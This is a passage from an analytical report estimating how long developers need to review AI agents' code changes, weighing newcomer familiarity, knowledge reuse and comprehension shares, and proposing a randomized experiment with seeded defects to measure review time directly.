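The index covers only working out the intent and writing feedback, so that result doesn't establish that reviewers spend less time understanding AI's changes. Checking how a change fits into the surrounding code is also comprehension, as is some of the time spent running it. We can't tell from ranks whether the hours rose or fell, either. The survey suggests that a reviewer's comprehension involves a different mix of activities from an author's, so there is no reason to expect the two to take equally long.

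The calculation is most likely to overestimate review time for a small change that was hard to locate, and to underestimate it for a large change that was easy to locate but affects a lot of other code.

### Whether the averages fit someone new to the code

The calculation almost certainly gives too few hours for a newcomer, because the participants in both main logging studies worked on their own projects. *CG-Diff* (2026), a study of a tool that arranges a code change according to which functions call each other, has the opposite limitation. Its seven participants had never seen the code before, and it warns that reviewers usually have some familiarity with the code they review.

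If a newcomer needs *k* times as long to understand the change as someone who knows the project, the ceiling becomes 1/(*k* × *s*). METR's contractors took 8 minutes to judge a finished solution and its maintainers took 3.5, so *k* was about 2.3. For a change that would take a maintainer eight hours to write, the middle estimate rises from 4.6 hours to 10.6. The ceiling is 0.75, so the company would have saved time by asking the maintainer to write the change by hand. With the low share of 20%, the newcomer needs 3.7 hours and the ceiling is 2.2.

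This estimate of *k* comes from very small tasks, and the contractors' judgements were also less consistent. It may be too high for a long task, where the time spent getting to know the project is spread over more hours, or too low for a reviewer who wants to be as reliable as a maintainer. The break-even point doesn't depend on this estimate. With a share of 58%, reviewing takes longer than the original work when *k* exceeds 1.7.

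If the eight hours are already an outsider's time, as they are on METR's tasks, the multiplier would count the same learning twice. In that case, *s* should be raised above 58% instead, because an outsider spends a larger share of their time learning the project.

### Whether the pauses were comprehension

Counting pauses as comprehension makes the estimated hours too high if developers spent some of the pauses on other things. If 30% of the pause time in the Pharo study was not comprehension, the share falls to 50% and the ceiling rises from 1.4 to 2. If half of the pause time was not comprehension, the ceiling rises to 2.7.

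Time logged as comprehension can be irrelevant to a review even when the author spent it thinking about the program. For example, an author may pause to decide how to write a loop, but a reviewer doesn't have to make that decision.

The comprehension that the logging tools miss pushes the estimate the other way, but for the Pharo figure this is probably the smaller error.

### Whether the reviewer can use the knowledge again

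A person who reviews ten changes to the payment service doesn't have to relearn how it handles suspensions each time. Xia and colleagues say that newcomers become more familiar with business logic as they stay on a project. At Microsoft, reviewers' comments on a file became more useful until about their fifth review of it.

Suppose that half of the 4.6 hours for a first review goes into learning about the service in general. Each later review then takes 2.3 hours, and ten reviews take 2.5 hours each on average. The ceiling for an eight-hour change rises from 1.7 to 3.1. Ignoring the reuse of this knowledge therefore makes the estimate of review hours too high for someone who starts as a newcomer and stays.

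Reusing knowledge of the code lowers the estimate less for regular members of a team, because the average share from the logging studies already includes this saving: the developers in them were reusing what they knew. It doesn't lower the estimate for someone who reviews one change in each of ten services.

Agents may also make this knowledge go out of date faster. A reviewer who learned the payment service in March can't rely on much of that knowledge in June if agents have rewritten half the files since. *(Im)Paired Programming* expresses doubt that reviewing edits with current tools can ever replace writing code as a way of learning it. If that is right, people who only review will build up less knowledge they can reuse than the developers whose logs the 58% figure came from.

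### A measurement that would replace the calculation

An experiment could measure a reviewer's hours directly instead of estimating them from a comprehension share. It would involve two teams at one company, each responsible for its own service, and an AI agent that makes changes to both services. Each reviewer would get six changes in random order, three from their own service and three from the other. Members of both teams would review each change, so a difficult change couldn't make unfamiliar code look harder to review than it is.

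This assigns the code at random but not developers' familiarity with it, since people may have joined a team because they were already good at that kind of work. A company that is hiring could randomize familiarity too, by randomly assigning new developers to spend their first month on one of the two services before the reviews.

In each set of three, two changes each contain one seeded defect and the third contains none, to catch reviewers who object to everything. Some defects should be visible in the diff, such as a wrong condition, and others should depend on code the agent did not touch, as the caching fault does. *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment on whether file order affects review, also seeded defects, but in a self-contained change that belonged to no existing project, to keep earlier knowledge from influencing the result. Here the aim is to measure that influence.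 The defect's position should still be random, because Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers find fewer defects in the files they see last.

The log would record the time from opening the change to giving a verdict, and prompts at random times would identify time spent on anything else. It wouldn't need to separate comprehension from navigation. After each verdict, and before learning whether there was a defect, reviewers would answer questions about which other parts of the program use the changed code and how the change would affect them.

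Some developers from each team should also make the same changes by hand. Dividing the reviewers' time by these developers' time gives the ratio that *s* stands in for.

Measuring only time would reward reviewers who approve everything in two minutes. One way to avoid this is to compare how long people take to reach the same result, as in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active time to make the same script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight. A review experiment could likewise record which defects people had found after 15, 30 and 60 minutes, and calculate how long reviewers who don't know the code need to find as many as the service's own team finds in 30 minutes.

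If reviewers find 80% of the defects in familiar code and 60% in unfamiliar code, the experiment would need about 80 reviews of defective changes in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Forty reviewers could provide these by reviewing six changes each. At an hour per review, that would take 240 hours of developers' time, not much more than the 197 hours in the Pharo study.

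Keeping people in the experiment may be harder than recruiting them. *First Come First Served* avoided larger changes partly because its researchers expected longer reviews to make more participants give up. Here, those who find the unfamiliar service hardest to understand are the most likely to give up. The analysis should count an abandoned review as a missed defect, because dropping these participants would exclude the same kind of person as the newcomer whose 96 hours Xia and colleagues left out.
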